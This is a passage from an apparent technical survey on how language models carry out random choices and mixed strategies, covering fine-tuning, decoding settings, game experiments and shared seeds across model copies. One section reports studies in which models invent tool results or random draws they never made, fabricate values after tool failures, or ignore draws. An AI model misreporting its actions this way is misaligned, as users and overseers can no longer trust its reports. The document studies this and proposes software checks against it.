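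The base models score about the same as a player who ignores the stated probabilities and always chooses evenly among the options, which would average 0.18 on these five targets. Their lower scores therefore don't show that they follow instructions to randomize. On the 70/30 choice, the base models from the three other families beat a fair coin, with distances of 0.03 to 0.15 against the coin's 0.2, but on the two uneven five-way targets their distances were 0.30 to 0.37. Post-training mostly takes away variety, and going back to the base model would not give accurate mixtures. In one case post-training helped, improving Llama 3.1 8B's distance on the 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

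A model that loses variety in its moves is easier for an opponent to beat. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game with seven spots. The opponent could read the model's probabilities before each round and played the best reply to its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Tulu is a publicly documented post-training recipe.

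| Version | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, preference optimization | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | −38.0 |
| Perfect randomizer | 0 | 71.4 |

The post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. They also avoided repeating themselves. When asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10, most of them usually wrote ten different numbers, which happens by chance about once in 650 tries. The base models' lists most often contained three repeats, as random sequences do.

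Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, prompted models for a random whole number from 1 to 30 and calculated the probability of every possible answer from each model's scores instead of counting answers. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, the tuned model was further from an even spread. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum, and the tuned version answered 17 with a probability above 0.999. Tuning doesn't always favour 17, however. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B preferred 17, while the tuned version answered 15 with probability 0.993.

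Tuning also adds biases that affect whole groups of numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, the base models chose multiples of ten about as often as uniform sampling would, while the tuned models almost never chose them. The base models saw two worked examples and the tuned models saw a chat request, so the prompt format may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain the results of Jang and colleagues' fixed-prompt experiment.

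### Why rewards favour a single answer

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the model answers A with probability p, and the two answers earn rewards r(A) and r(B), its expected reward is

p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B).

Suppose a prompt asks for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model answers A with probability p. A grader who sees one answer at a time can't tell whether the model is randomizing, because both letters are allowed. The expected reward is linear in p, so if the grader even slightly prefers A because it is the likelier letter, the model earns the most by always answering A (p = 1). If the two rewards are exactly equal, every value of p earns the same reward, and training doesn't move the model toward 0.7.

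Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the best probabilities satisfy

P(A) / P(B) = (starting P(A) / starting P(B)) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

Suppose a model initially answers A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the reward for A is 0.5 higher than for B, and β is 0.1. Training to the optimum raises the odds of A from 2.3:1 to about 346:1, so the model answers A 99.7 percent of the time. Direct preference optimization targets the same optimum without a separate reward model.

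Rewards can't be the whole cause, because OLMo-2's distance had already risen after supervised fine-tuning. That stage trains the model to imitate examples, including whatever variety they contain. Most instruction data probably has one good answer per request and few requests for random choices, so the model learns to commit to one answer.

A reward can favour mixing if it depends on how often the model gives each answer. For example, a developer could score 100 answers together by how close their share of As is to 70 percent. An opponent who adapts has a similar effect. If the guard of the two storerooms watches A on more than 70 percent of nights, the thief does better by robbing B, and then B becomes the better room to watch. The reverse happens below 70 percent. But two learners who adapt to each other like this may circle the equilibrium without settling there.

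Distribution matching removes the problem by making the probabilities themselves the target. For 70/30, training minimizes the loss

−0.7 × ln(p) − 0.3 × ln(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.39 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

### An early version for even choices

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, used the general form of this loss:

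L = −Σ P*(y) × ln P(y),

where y runs over the possible answers, P* is the target distribution and P is the model's. The loss equals the entropy of the target, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the target. That divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. Each answer needs an end marker, because otherwise "10" could never be more likely than "1", the text it begins with.

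They first trained three models to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 10. Before training, Llama 2 13B's answers had an entropy of 1.07, which is about the variety of an even choice among three numbers. Training raised this to 2.29, out of a maximum of 2.30. They also trained the models on a sample of 200 American baby names. After this training, Llama 2 gave 490 different names in 1,000 attempts, up from 129, and most of its answers were not among the 200. A real sample of 1,000 babies had 714 different names.

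The training carried over to new requests. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 chose numbers nearly evenly from 1 to 45. In another test with six kinds of request, including fruits, countries and occupations, training on five of them increased the variety of answers to the sixth.

However, the number tests all had uniform target distributions. A model can pass them by learning to spread its answers evenly, without learning to follow probabilities stated in a prompt. If asked for a 70/30 split, such a model would produce a 50/50 split.

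### Calibration Fine-Tuning

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) also trained models on uneven targets. Each prompt contains a distribution's name, its parameters and an instruction to give exactly one random number. The 1,988 training prompts cover 24 families of distributions, such as the bell curve and the binomial. They kept another 12 families for testing, including a choice between 0 and 1 with a stated probability and a choice among six numbers, each with its own stated probability.

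They compared two ways of training, with soft targets and with hard targets. Soft targets give the model the right probability for every possible next token. To calculate these, the training program arranges all the possible answers in a tree that branches wherever two answers first differ. Take four two-digit answers, with one token per digit: 14 with probability 0.4, 21 with 0.3, 26 with 0.2 and 28 with 0.1. The tree gives these targets:

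- At the start, the digit 1 has probability 0.4 and the digit 2 has 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6.
- After a 1, the next digit is always 4.
- After a 2, the next digit is 1 with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, 6 with probability 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33, and 8 with probability 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17.
- After two digits, the end marker has probability 1.

Multiplying along a path gives back the probability of the whole answer, for example 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for 21.

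For each training example, the program draws one answer from the target distribution, say 21. At the start, after the 2 and after the 21, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with the targets, then averages the three results. With hard targets, the program also draws an answer, but it trains the model only to predict the drawn tokens, in this case a 2, then a 1, then the end marker.

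The difference is easiest to see at the first digit. Suppose the model starts with a 2 with probability 0.98 and with a 1 with probability 0.02. The soft-target loss there is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.02) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.98) ≈ 0.90,

and it pushes the model toward 1 whichever answer the program has drawn. With hard targets, a drawn 21 pushes the model further toward 2, although only slightly (the loss is 0.02). Only a drawn 14 pushes it back, with a loss of 3.91. Over many draws the average hard-target loss is 1.58, which is the soft-target loss plus the target's fixed entropy of 0.67. Both methods therefore aim at the same probabilities, but hard targets need many draws to get there.

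Baldelli and colleagues gave hard-target training about ten times as many updates as soft-target training, 1,988 against 189. When they gave both methods the same number of updates, the results were statistically indistinguishable. Both methods take little compute. On four A100 GPUs, the median run took 1.8 minutes with soft targets and 18.3 minutes with hard ones. Both train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original weights unchanged.

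### How accurate the trained models are

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models from four model families, ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 answers per test prompt at temperature 1 and measured how far the answers would have to move, on average, to match the target distribution. They then divided this distance by the width of the target's middle 90 percent. For a choice between 0 and 1 with a probability such as 0.7, the result is the total variation distance. The table shows the median over the 12 new families for five of the models.

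| Model | Before training | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.332 | 0.154 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.247 | 0.135 | 0.156 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

Before training, a few absurd answers roughly doubled GPT-OSS's score. When asked for a draw from a distribution with a mean of 1, it once gave a 32-digit number.

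The errors typically fell by a factor of two to four but remained large. A perfect sampler would score about 0.01 on a bell curve by chance alone. An error of 0.1 on a 70/30 choice would make it 80/20 or 60/40, and the thief in the storeroom game would then get 2.4 or 2.8 a night instead of 2.1. The medians don't show how accurate the models were on two-way choices specifically. Hard-target training did better on familiar families with new parameters, where Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS scored about 0.05. The models in Foster's experiment missed by 3 percentage points or less when they used a random-number tool.

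The improvement doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt. Baldelli and colleagues tried four other wordings, and the trained models' worst result was better than the untrained models' best. Changing the temperature couldn't replace the training. Even when they picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest untrained model, Qwen3 0.6B, beat both of its trained versions.

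String Seed of Thought also did worse than training. The comparison probably favours training, because most of the 12 distribution families are continuous or produce counts, and Misaki and Akiba got better results from String Seed of Thought with coin flips than with decimal numbers.

### Transfer and side effects

Training on number prompts also made answers to requests in ordinary language more even. Before training, Qwen3 14B answered "Wednesday" in 80 percent of calls when asked for a random day of the week. After training, its most frequent day came up in about 40 percent of calls, still well above the 14 percent that an even choice would give. Training with soft targets also made the model vary the position of the correct answer more evenly when it wrote medical multiple-choice questions, and the distance from an even spread fell from 0.284 to 0.184.

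Other models' output became more varied but lower in quality. GPT-OSS's quiz answers became better balanced, but after soft-target training only 21 percent of its questions had the required format, down from 100 percent. With hard targets, it once recommended a "2023 Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", a car that doesn't exist. The two Llama models instead gave fewer distinct answers to open requests after training.

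The clearest loss of general ability was in arithmetic. On school-level word problems, the average score across the 12 models fell from 0.494 to 0.321 with soft targets and to 0.414 with hard ones. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short, direct answers may discourage the long reasoning such problems need. Average scores on three tests of knowledge and common sense rose slightly.

This matters for mixed strategies because a player often has to calculate the right probabilities before drawing. Baldelli and colleagues used six kinds of test, none with an opponent, so their results are relevant to carrying out a mixed strategy but not to finding the right probabilities. West and Potts tested models in games with an opponent, but those models had only ordinary post-training.

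### Dependence on the decoding settings

Training sets the probabilities for one temperature. Baldelli and colleagues' soft-target loss includes the temperature as a setting, and they trained and tested at 1. If a model has learned exactly 90/10 at that setting, its odds at temperature T are 9 to the power 1/T:

| Temperature | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 98.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 95.8 | 4.2 |
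| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 |

A developer who knows that the model will run at temperature 0.7 could train it at 0.7 instead. A user who can't change the temperature could adjust the request. At temperature 0.5, for example, the user would have to ask a perfectly trained model for a 60.4/39.6 split to get 70/30.

The adjustment gets harder when answers have several tokens because, as Ansari points out, the temperature acts on each token and not on the answer as a whole. In the four-number example, the likeliest answer is 14, but the likeliest first digit is 2. Lowering the temperature favours the 2:

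| Answer | Temperature 1 (%) | Temperature 0.5 (%) | Temperature 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 40 | 31 | 0 |
| 21 | 30 | 45 | 100 |
| 26 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 28 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Single-letter labels such as A and B avoid this problem.

Top-p sampling can remove the rarer action completely. If a model is trained to choose A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, A alone reaches a cut-off of 0.9, so B is never sampled. If training left A at 89.9 percent, B could still be sampled. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises A's probability from 90 to 95.8 percent, so even a cut-off of 0.95 then removes B.

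Ansari found that a top-p cut-off of 0.95 usually changed little at temperature 1, adding a median of 0.035 to the distance from an even spread. At temperature 0.7, however, it left Qwen3 0.6B with 5 of the 30 numbers on one computer and 11 on another. The weights and prompt were the same, but the computers rounded differently, and these tiny differences changed which numbers were kept. It is therefore safer to turn top-p off and use the temperature from training when relying on a trained distribution.

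### When the model reasons first

Baldelli and colleagues switched reasoning off in training and in their sampling tests, so the model learned the right probabilities only for an answer that comes directly after the prompt. If the model reasons first and settles on A or B while doing so, the trained probabilities no longer determine its answer.

Training could instead target the distribution of final answers, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. A tree can't list every possible piece of reasoning, so the training program would have to generate many complete responses to each prompt and compare their final answers with the target distribution. This would take far more compute than the short runs described above.

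Another option is to split the work into two calls. In the first, the model reasons about the game and writes down its probabilities. In the second, with reasoning off, it sees only the options and the probabilities and gives one answer. The software could load the trained adapter only for the second call, which should keep it from harming the arithmetic in the first. But once the model has written down the probabilities, the software can also draw the action itself. Baldelli and colleagues note that a pseudo-random number generator is exact and takes less compute when the distribution is stated. They see training as useful for requests such as naming a random city, where nobody has listed the options or their probabilities.

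## Getting the model to use the draw and abide by it

A random number affects the output only if the model requests it and acts on it. Current models almost always do both when the prompt states the probabilities, but some often skip the draw when they have to decide whether to randomize, as in a game.

### Foster's game with an optional tool

In Foster's version of matching pennies, a player called Row chooses Top or Bottom while a player called Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. The prizes, in multiples of a base prize, are:

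| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. Column's prizes don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time whatever k is. Column should play Left with the probability q that makes Row's two actions equally good:

kq + (1 − q) = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/k.

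At k = 8, Column should therefore play Left 12.5 percent of the time.

The prompt listed the prizes but didn't mention equilibrium or randomizing. After reasoning, each of the six models, playing as Row, chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at k = 8. In the original experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of human players also chose Top. Foster then offered the models the random-number tool, again as an option.

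To measure how far an opponent could exploit each model, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, then used one half to pick the opponent's best fixed action and the other to measure what that action earned. The table shows the opponent's gain over the equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all values of k.

| Model | Decisions with a draw, k = 4 and 8 (%) | Top as Row with tool, k = 8 (%) | Opponent's gain without tool (%) | Opponent's gain with tool (%) |
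|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 55 | 25.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 58 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94 | 53 | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62 | 74 | 21.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 78 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 99 | 24.1 | 11.1 |

Haiku drew in 2,139 of its 2,160 decisions, and its choices differed from the equilibrium probabilities by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a perfect randomizer. The opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its gains against the other four models were clearly above zero, ranging from about 4 to 14 percent.

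Haiku and Luna may still be exploitable. Foster collected a quarter as many replies from the commercial models, so the estimates for them are much less certain. Luna's gain is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, but only Qwen3.8's is clearly above zero. An opponent who knew Haiku's exact probabilities might gain as much as 14 percent, by Foster's upper bound.

Gemma drew in 98 percent of its decisions at k = 2, where the game is symmetric and neither action looks better. When Row's top prize was higher, it drew in only 7 percent (4 percent as Row and 10 percent as Column), so it seems to have used the tool only to break ties.

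Some models drew often but still chose Left at the wrong rate. Nemotron drew in 94 percent of decisions at k = 4 and 8 and was still the easiest model to exploit, because as Column it chose Left far too often. Gemini drew in 422 of its 720 Column decisions at those values of k but chose Left only 14 times. Applying the equilibrium probabilities to those draws would have produced about 89 Lefts. Foster checked how models converted numbers into choices only in the task with stated probabilities, so it isn't clear whether Gemini used a much lower cut-off here or ignored the numbers.

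### Computing the mixture and then arguing for one action

Models that play one action have often worked out the right mixture first. Foster read 68 replies from the runs without the tool. Gemma and Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium correctly in all 28 of their replies and then chose a single action. Haiku did the same in 17 of its 20 replies and got the mixture wrong or left it unfinished in the other three. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Yang and Zhang found the same gap between reasoning and play in their own version of the game.

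Most replies that chose Right when playing as Column cited its larger equilibrium probability, which is the same mistake as answering A every time when told to choose A with probability 0.7. Those that chose Left said that both actions earn the same in equilibrium, then picked the one with the higher total earnings for the two players.

Both actions earn the same against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mixture, so a fixed choice does no worse than mixing. But an opponent who can predict the choice has no reason to keep mixing. As Row, Gemini mostly predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the big prize, so it played Right. If Gemini played both sides this way with a base prize of $100, Row would earn $100 every time, whereas Bottom would have earned $200.

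The answer format may have made things worse. Foster's prompt told the models to end with "Therefore, I choose" and a letter, so they could not answer with a mixture.

### Yang's ready-made random choices

With Foster's tool, the model still has to turn a number into an action. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, removed that step by offering models a finished random choice. (This is Lingyu Yang, not the Yang of *Failure to Mix*.)

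In the game, which comes from an old Chinese story about a horse race, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. Each round, both players pick an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse earns a point, or they split the point if they tie. Picking uniformly at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before every move, the software privately offered each model one of its remaining horses, drawn at random. The model could take it or pick another.

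Five models played each other and themselves, and each pairing played ten tournaments with each of three prompts. One prompt included the story and encouraged clever play, one gave only the rules, and one stated that uniform random choice was the equilibrium.

Yang scored the models by how much better their moves fitted a player who tries to randomize than one who ignores the offers. The first player takes the offered horse 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the remaining horses. With seven horses left, taking the offered horse multiplies the odds that the model is trying to randomize by 4.6, and refusing it multiplies them by 0.4.

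The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored low with every prompt. Doubao kept sending out its fastest horses early. The three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the offers much more when told in the prompt that random choice was the equilibrium, especially against each other. Against the weaker models, they returned to their own strategies. With the story prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, but in later rounds it suspected that the best strategy was more complicated.

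This early result comes from 2025 models and ten short tournaments per pair, and Yang reports no significance tests. A refusal isn't always a mistake, because a planned reply can earn more than a random one against a player who always leads with the fastest horses.

Still, Yang's results fit Foster's. A hint that random play is the equilibrium made the stronger models randomize more, and stated probabilities had a similar effect in Foster's task. Without such guidance, models in both experiments often didn't use the randomness available to them, so putting a random number in every prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

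### Ways of not abiding by a draw

A model can fail to abide by a draw in several ways, and each looks different in the logs if the software records every number, message and action.

| What the model does | Trace in the logs | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to draw | A decision without a tool call | Reject any answer that comes without a draw | Documented |
| Draws but ignores the number | An action that doesn't fit the number under the written mapping | Have the software apply the mapping | Documented |
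| Draws again after an unwelcome result | Several numbers for one decision, with an action that fits a later one | Answer repeated requests with the first number | Only possible |
| Fixes the mapping after seeing the number | No mapping in the text before the draw, or different mappings in similar decisions | Release the number only once the mapping is in writing | Only possible |
| Reports a draw that it never made | A number in the answer that isn't in the software's log | Check every reported number against the log | Documented |

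In the clearest case of an ignored number, GPT-4o wrote down a number of its own and then gave an answer that didn't match it. Models very rarely requested a second draw in Foster's experiments, and nothing shows that they did so to avoid the first result. Gemma switched between two mappings at even odds, but this doesn't show that it chose the mapping late.

The surrounding software can cause the same bias as a second draw if it discards malformed replies and retries with a new number. Suppose the target is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and half of the model's replies are malformed when the draw calls for B, but none are when it calls for A. The probability of A then rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15) ≈ 0.82. A retry should therefore reuse the original number.

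Models often invent draws when they have no tool. Besides the imagined draws in Gemma's and Nemotron's reasoning, Foster found them in 36 percent of Gemini's reasoning summaries and 8 percent of Haiku's. Models can also invent draws when a tool is available. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports how often 13 models stated a tool result when no tool had run. Among runs that ended in a wrong answer, the rate ranged from 0 to 42.5 percent across models.

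The surrounding software partly caused the errors. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 wrong runs in which no tool ran, the model requested the tool and gave a final answer in the same message. The software read the final answer first and ended the run before the draw could happen, so the answer gave the result that the model expected. Software can prevent this by stopping the output as soon as the model requests a draw.

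A model can also invent a value when its tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) made tools return unusable results in 1,024 test items. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support or gave a made-up reason for declining. No response was dishonest when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3 percent when the tool reported "ok" and returned something like an empty or corrupted value. A random-number tool that fails should therefore return an explicit error. The tools in that test looked up data in internal systems, so the rate for random numbers could differ.

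### Letting the software draw and act

The strongest remedy is to take the draw away from the model altogether. The model states probabilities, and the surrounding software does the rest:

1. The software describes the situation and lists the permitted actions.
2. The model reasons as long as it needs to and ends with a probability for each action, for example {"A": 0.7, "B": 0.3}.
3. The software checks that every action is on the list, that no probability is negative and that they add up to 1.
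4. It logs the probabilities, draws an action and carries it out.

In Python, the draw takes one line after `import secrets`:

```
action = secrets.SystemRandom().choices(["A", "B"], weights=[0.7, 0.3])[0]
```

The model never receives a number, so it can't redraw, ignore the result or change the mapping. If the model has to carry out the action itself, for example by writing a message, the software still has to check that the model performed the selected action.

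Jang and colleagues compared this arrangement with direct sampling on five target distributions. When GPT-4o chose one option per call, the average total variation distance between its answers and the target was 0.52. With seven other prompts that asked for one choice at a time, the average was still 0.43 or more. When the model wrote the probabilities as JSON and a program made 200 draws from them, the average fell to 0.03. Even exact probabilities would give about 0.04 with that many draws, so the model's probabilities were probably right and the remaining error was due to chance.

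This test was easy, though, because the prompt contained the target and the model only had to copy it. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and had the model estimate how people's answers were distributed. The error was 0.22 when the model described the distribution in one call and 0.46 when it was asked to answer as 100 different people. Describing still did better on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, with an error of 0.34 against 0.49. So stating probabilities is more accurate than sampling even when the model has to estimate them, but the errors are no longer negligible.

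The check in step 3 is necessary, especially with small models. In the survey test, Qwen2.5 7B gave a usable distribution for only 82 of the 100 questions, and 18 of those were in prose instead of JSON.

If the model states its probabilities openly, an opponent might read them. This does little harm if the mixture is the equilibrium one, because, as Misaki and Akiba explain, a player who mixes in this way can expect the same payoff whatever the opponent does. But if a model guarding the two storerooms states 0.8 for A instead of 0.7, the thief can expect 2.4 from B and only 1.4 from A, so if he reads a leaked log, he will know to rob B. The draw itself has to stay secret until both sides have moved.

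The software can also choose only among actions that somebody has listed. Listing them is easy when there are two rooms or four servers. A price can be rounded to a few levels, and for an open task such as answering an offer, the model can write several replies and give each a probability. An action missing from the list can't be chosen. The list may change during a game, as it does in Yang's horse race, and then the model has to state new probabilities before every move.

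Finally, the software will carry out a bad strategy as faithfully as a good one. With the tool, Nemotron as Column chose Left in 30.6 percent of decisions at k = 8, where the equilibrium is 12.5 percent. Against that mixture, a Row player who always chooses Top earns

8 × 0.306 + 1 × 0.694 ≈ 3.14

base prizes on average, 68 percent more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.875. If Nemotron stated 30.6 percent as its probability, perfect draws would lose just as much.

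Asking for probabilities might still improve the strategy, since many of the replies Foster read contained the right mixture but didn't use it. Neither Foster nor Jang and colleagues tested this in a game. When the payoffs are known, the software can also check the stated mixture before it draws. For the guard, it would compute 7(1 − p) and 3p, and return the answer to the model if the larger were well above 2.1. In a game this small, the software could calculate the equilibrium itself, and the model would only have to estimate what each outcome is worth.

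## Whether copies of one model get independent draws

When several copies of a model act, or when software calls one model twice without a record of the first call, the outcome can depend on whether the draws are independent. A simple example is the absent-minded driver, a decision theory puzzle from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

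A man driving home at night has to leave the motorway at the second of two junctions. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first takes him into a dangerous area (worth 0), leaving at the second takes him home (worth 4), and driving past both means a night in a motel (worth 1).

He can't tell the junctions apart, so he needs one rule for both. If he makes a fresh draw at each junction and continues with probability p, he can expect

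0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. If he instead draws one number before setting off and uses it at both junctions, he either leaves at the first or drives past both, so he never gets home. The most he can then expect is 1, by always continuing. With p = 2/3 he expects only 2/3, half of what he would expect from fresh draws with the same probabilities.

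Piccione and Rubinstein claimed that the driver's best plan can conflict with what he would decide on reaching a junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations differ at the two stages but that there is no inconsistency. The plan with p = 2/3 passes a simple check. A driver who follows it always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so when he is at a junction, it is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. A driver who continues from the first junction can expect 2, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well. He therefore has no reason to abandon the plan, as long as he makes a new draw at the other junction.

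Two copies of a model with the same prompt are in much the same position as the absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two junctions he has reached. Neither copy knows which one it is, so both follow the same rule. If the software also gives them the same random number, they will always do the same thing.

### When copies should share a draw

Some tasks need the opposite. Suppose ten copies each store one part of a file, and the file is usable only if all the parts are on the same server. To balance the load, server A should get 70 percent of the files and server B 30 percent. If the copies draw independently, they all choose the same server with probability

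0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.028.

With one shared draw they always agree, and A still gets 70 percent of the files.

*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) mentions a real case in which independent draws would work badly. Engineers trace a sample of the requests that pass through a chain of programs, and a trace is complete only if every program records the same request. If five programs each recorded 1 percent of requests independently, all five would record the same request only once in ten billion requests. A specification still in development within OpenTelemetry, a standard for such tracing, describes how the programs can use a common random value to choose the same requests.

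### Where each copy's randomness comes from

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies teams of identical learning agents. It calls players homogeneous if the same input and random bits always lead to the same output. Copies of a language model fit this definition if they have the same settings and their arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Such copies can act differently only if their prompts or random bits differ. For their draws to be independent, the random bits that determine one copy's choice must also give no information about those that determine another's.

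Copies that get their random numbers from the operating system normally have independent draws. On one machine, every request advances the system's generator, and separate machines seed their generators from different hardware events. The exception is machines cloned from one snapshot, a saved image of a running machine that includes its memory. Operators do this because it is faster than booting each machine, but the image also includes the generator's state, so the clones can produce the same numbers until new input changes that state.

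Some virtualization software gives each clone a new identifier, and an operating system that supports this feature then adds fresh randomness to its generator. This protects programs that ask the operating system for every number, as Python's secrets module does, but not a generator that was already running inside a program. If the snapshot includes a Python session with a seeded random module, every clone's session continues the same sequence. The fixed seed that Gu and colleagues suspected in Google's sandbox would make sessions produce the same numbers even without cloning.

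Copies that seed a random number generator from the clock get the same draw if they read the same time. If 1,000 copies start within ten seconds and use the time in whole seconds, they have only about ten different seeds, so around 100 copies share each draw.

Each copy, taken alone, still chooses A 70 percent of the time over many runs, but the total in a single run varies far more than it should. With independent draws, about 700 copies choose A, with a standard deviation of

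√(1000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 14.

With ten draws shared by 100 copies each, the standard deviation is

100 × √(10 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 145.

In nearly 3 percent of runs, all 1,000 copies choose A.

A finer clock makes collisions rarer without ruling them out. If n copies take their seeds at random from m possible values, the expected number of pairs with the same seed is

n(n − 1) / (2m).

If 1,000 copies start at random times within ten seconds and each uses the current millisecond as its seed, about 50 pairs of copies are expected to share a seed. With random 64-bit seeds from the operating system, the expected number is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Clock seeds also tend to be close together, and neighbouring seeds can give related results. In Gu and colleagues' generator, for example, consecutive seeds give alternating odd and even numbers.

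A random number or nonce supplied in the prompt gives independent draws only if each copy receives its own and can't predict the others. The easiest mistake is to build one prompt that includes the random number and send it to every copy. If the number comes from a keyed hash, all the copies get the same number when the hashed message names the decision but not the copy. A developer can include the copy's identifier in the message when the draws should be independent and leave it out when the copies should act together.

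When a model writes its own random string, or has learned to match a distribution, independence depends on the token sampler. If the sampler uses new random numbers for each request, copies with the same prompt write different strings and choose independently. At temperature 0, they all write the same string and make the same choice. This also happens at temperature 1 if the requests share a prompt and a seed and the rest of the calculation is exactly repeatable. People who run models on their own computers can easily cause this by accident, because scripts often set a fixed seed at startup. If a script starts 20 worker processes that each set seed 42, all 20 begin with the same sequence of random numbers.

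Giving copies different prompts doesn't always make their draws independent, even when the model has been trained to answer with set probabilities. Suppose two copies have learned to answer A with probability 0.7, and their prompts describe different customers. If their samplers start from the same seed and the answer is the first token, both samplers use the same random numbers to pick it, so the copies will nearly always give the same letter.

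A cache can also make copies share one draw. To save money, some software stores a model's reply and returns it when the same prompt comes again. Every copy after the first then gets the first copy's answer, whatever the temperature.

### Why numerical noise is no substitute

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt sometimes produces different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Servers usually process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the network's sums. This can slightly shift the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and change which one it picks if the top two are almost tied.

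Rounding differences are not a dependable source of randomness for a direct choice between A and B, because they rarely affect the result. On the 70/30 choice, for example, GPT-4o's top two scores were so far apart that rounding would not normally change which was higher. Rounding is more likely to matter inside a long string, where near-ties are common and one changed character can change the result.

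Even when rounding noise changes a model's text, nobody controls how often it does, so the probability of a given answer could be anything from 0 to 1. The noise also may not be independent between copies, because two copies running on the same hardware with the same batch size can round in exactly the same way. Batch size depends on how many other requests arrive, so an outsider might influence it by sending requests.

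### Copies that turn identifiers into draws

A model may also use part of its prompt as an unintended source of randomness. Ezaki and colleagues tested what happens when several copies do this, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether copies choose independently.

In the main task, each copy in a group decides, without communicating with the others, whether to participate. The group's loss is (f − q)², where f is the fraction that participates and q is a target such as 1/3. The prompt doesn't ask for a random choice. It includes an irrelevant subject line and usually an agent_id, a 128-bit identifier written in hexadecimal.

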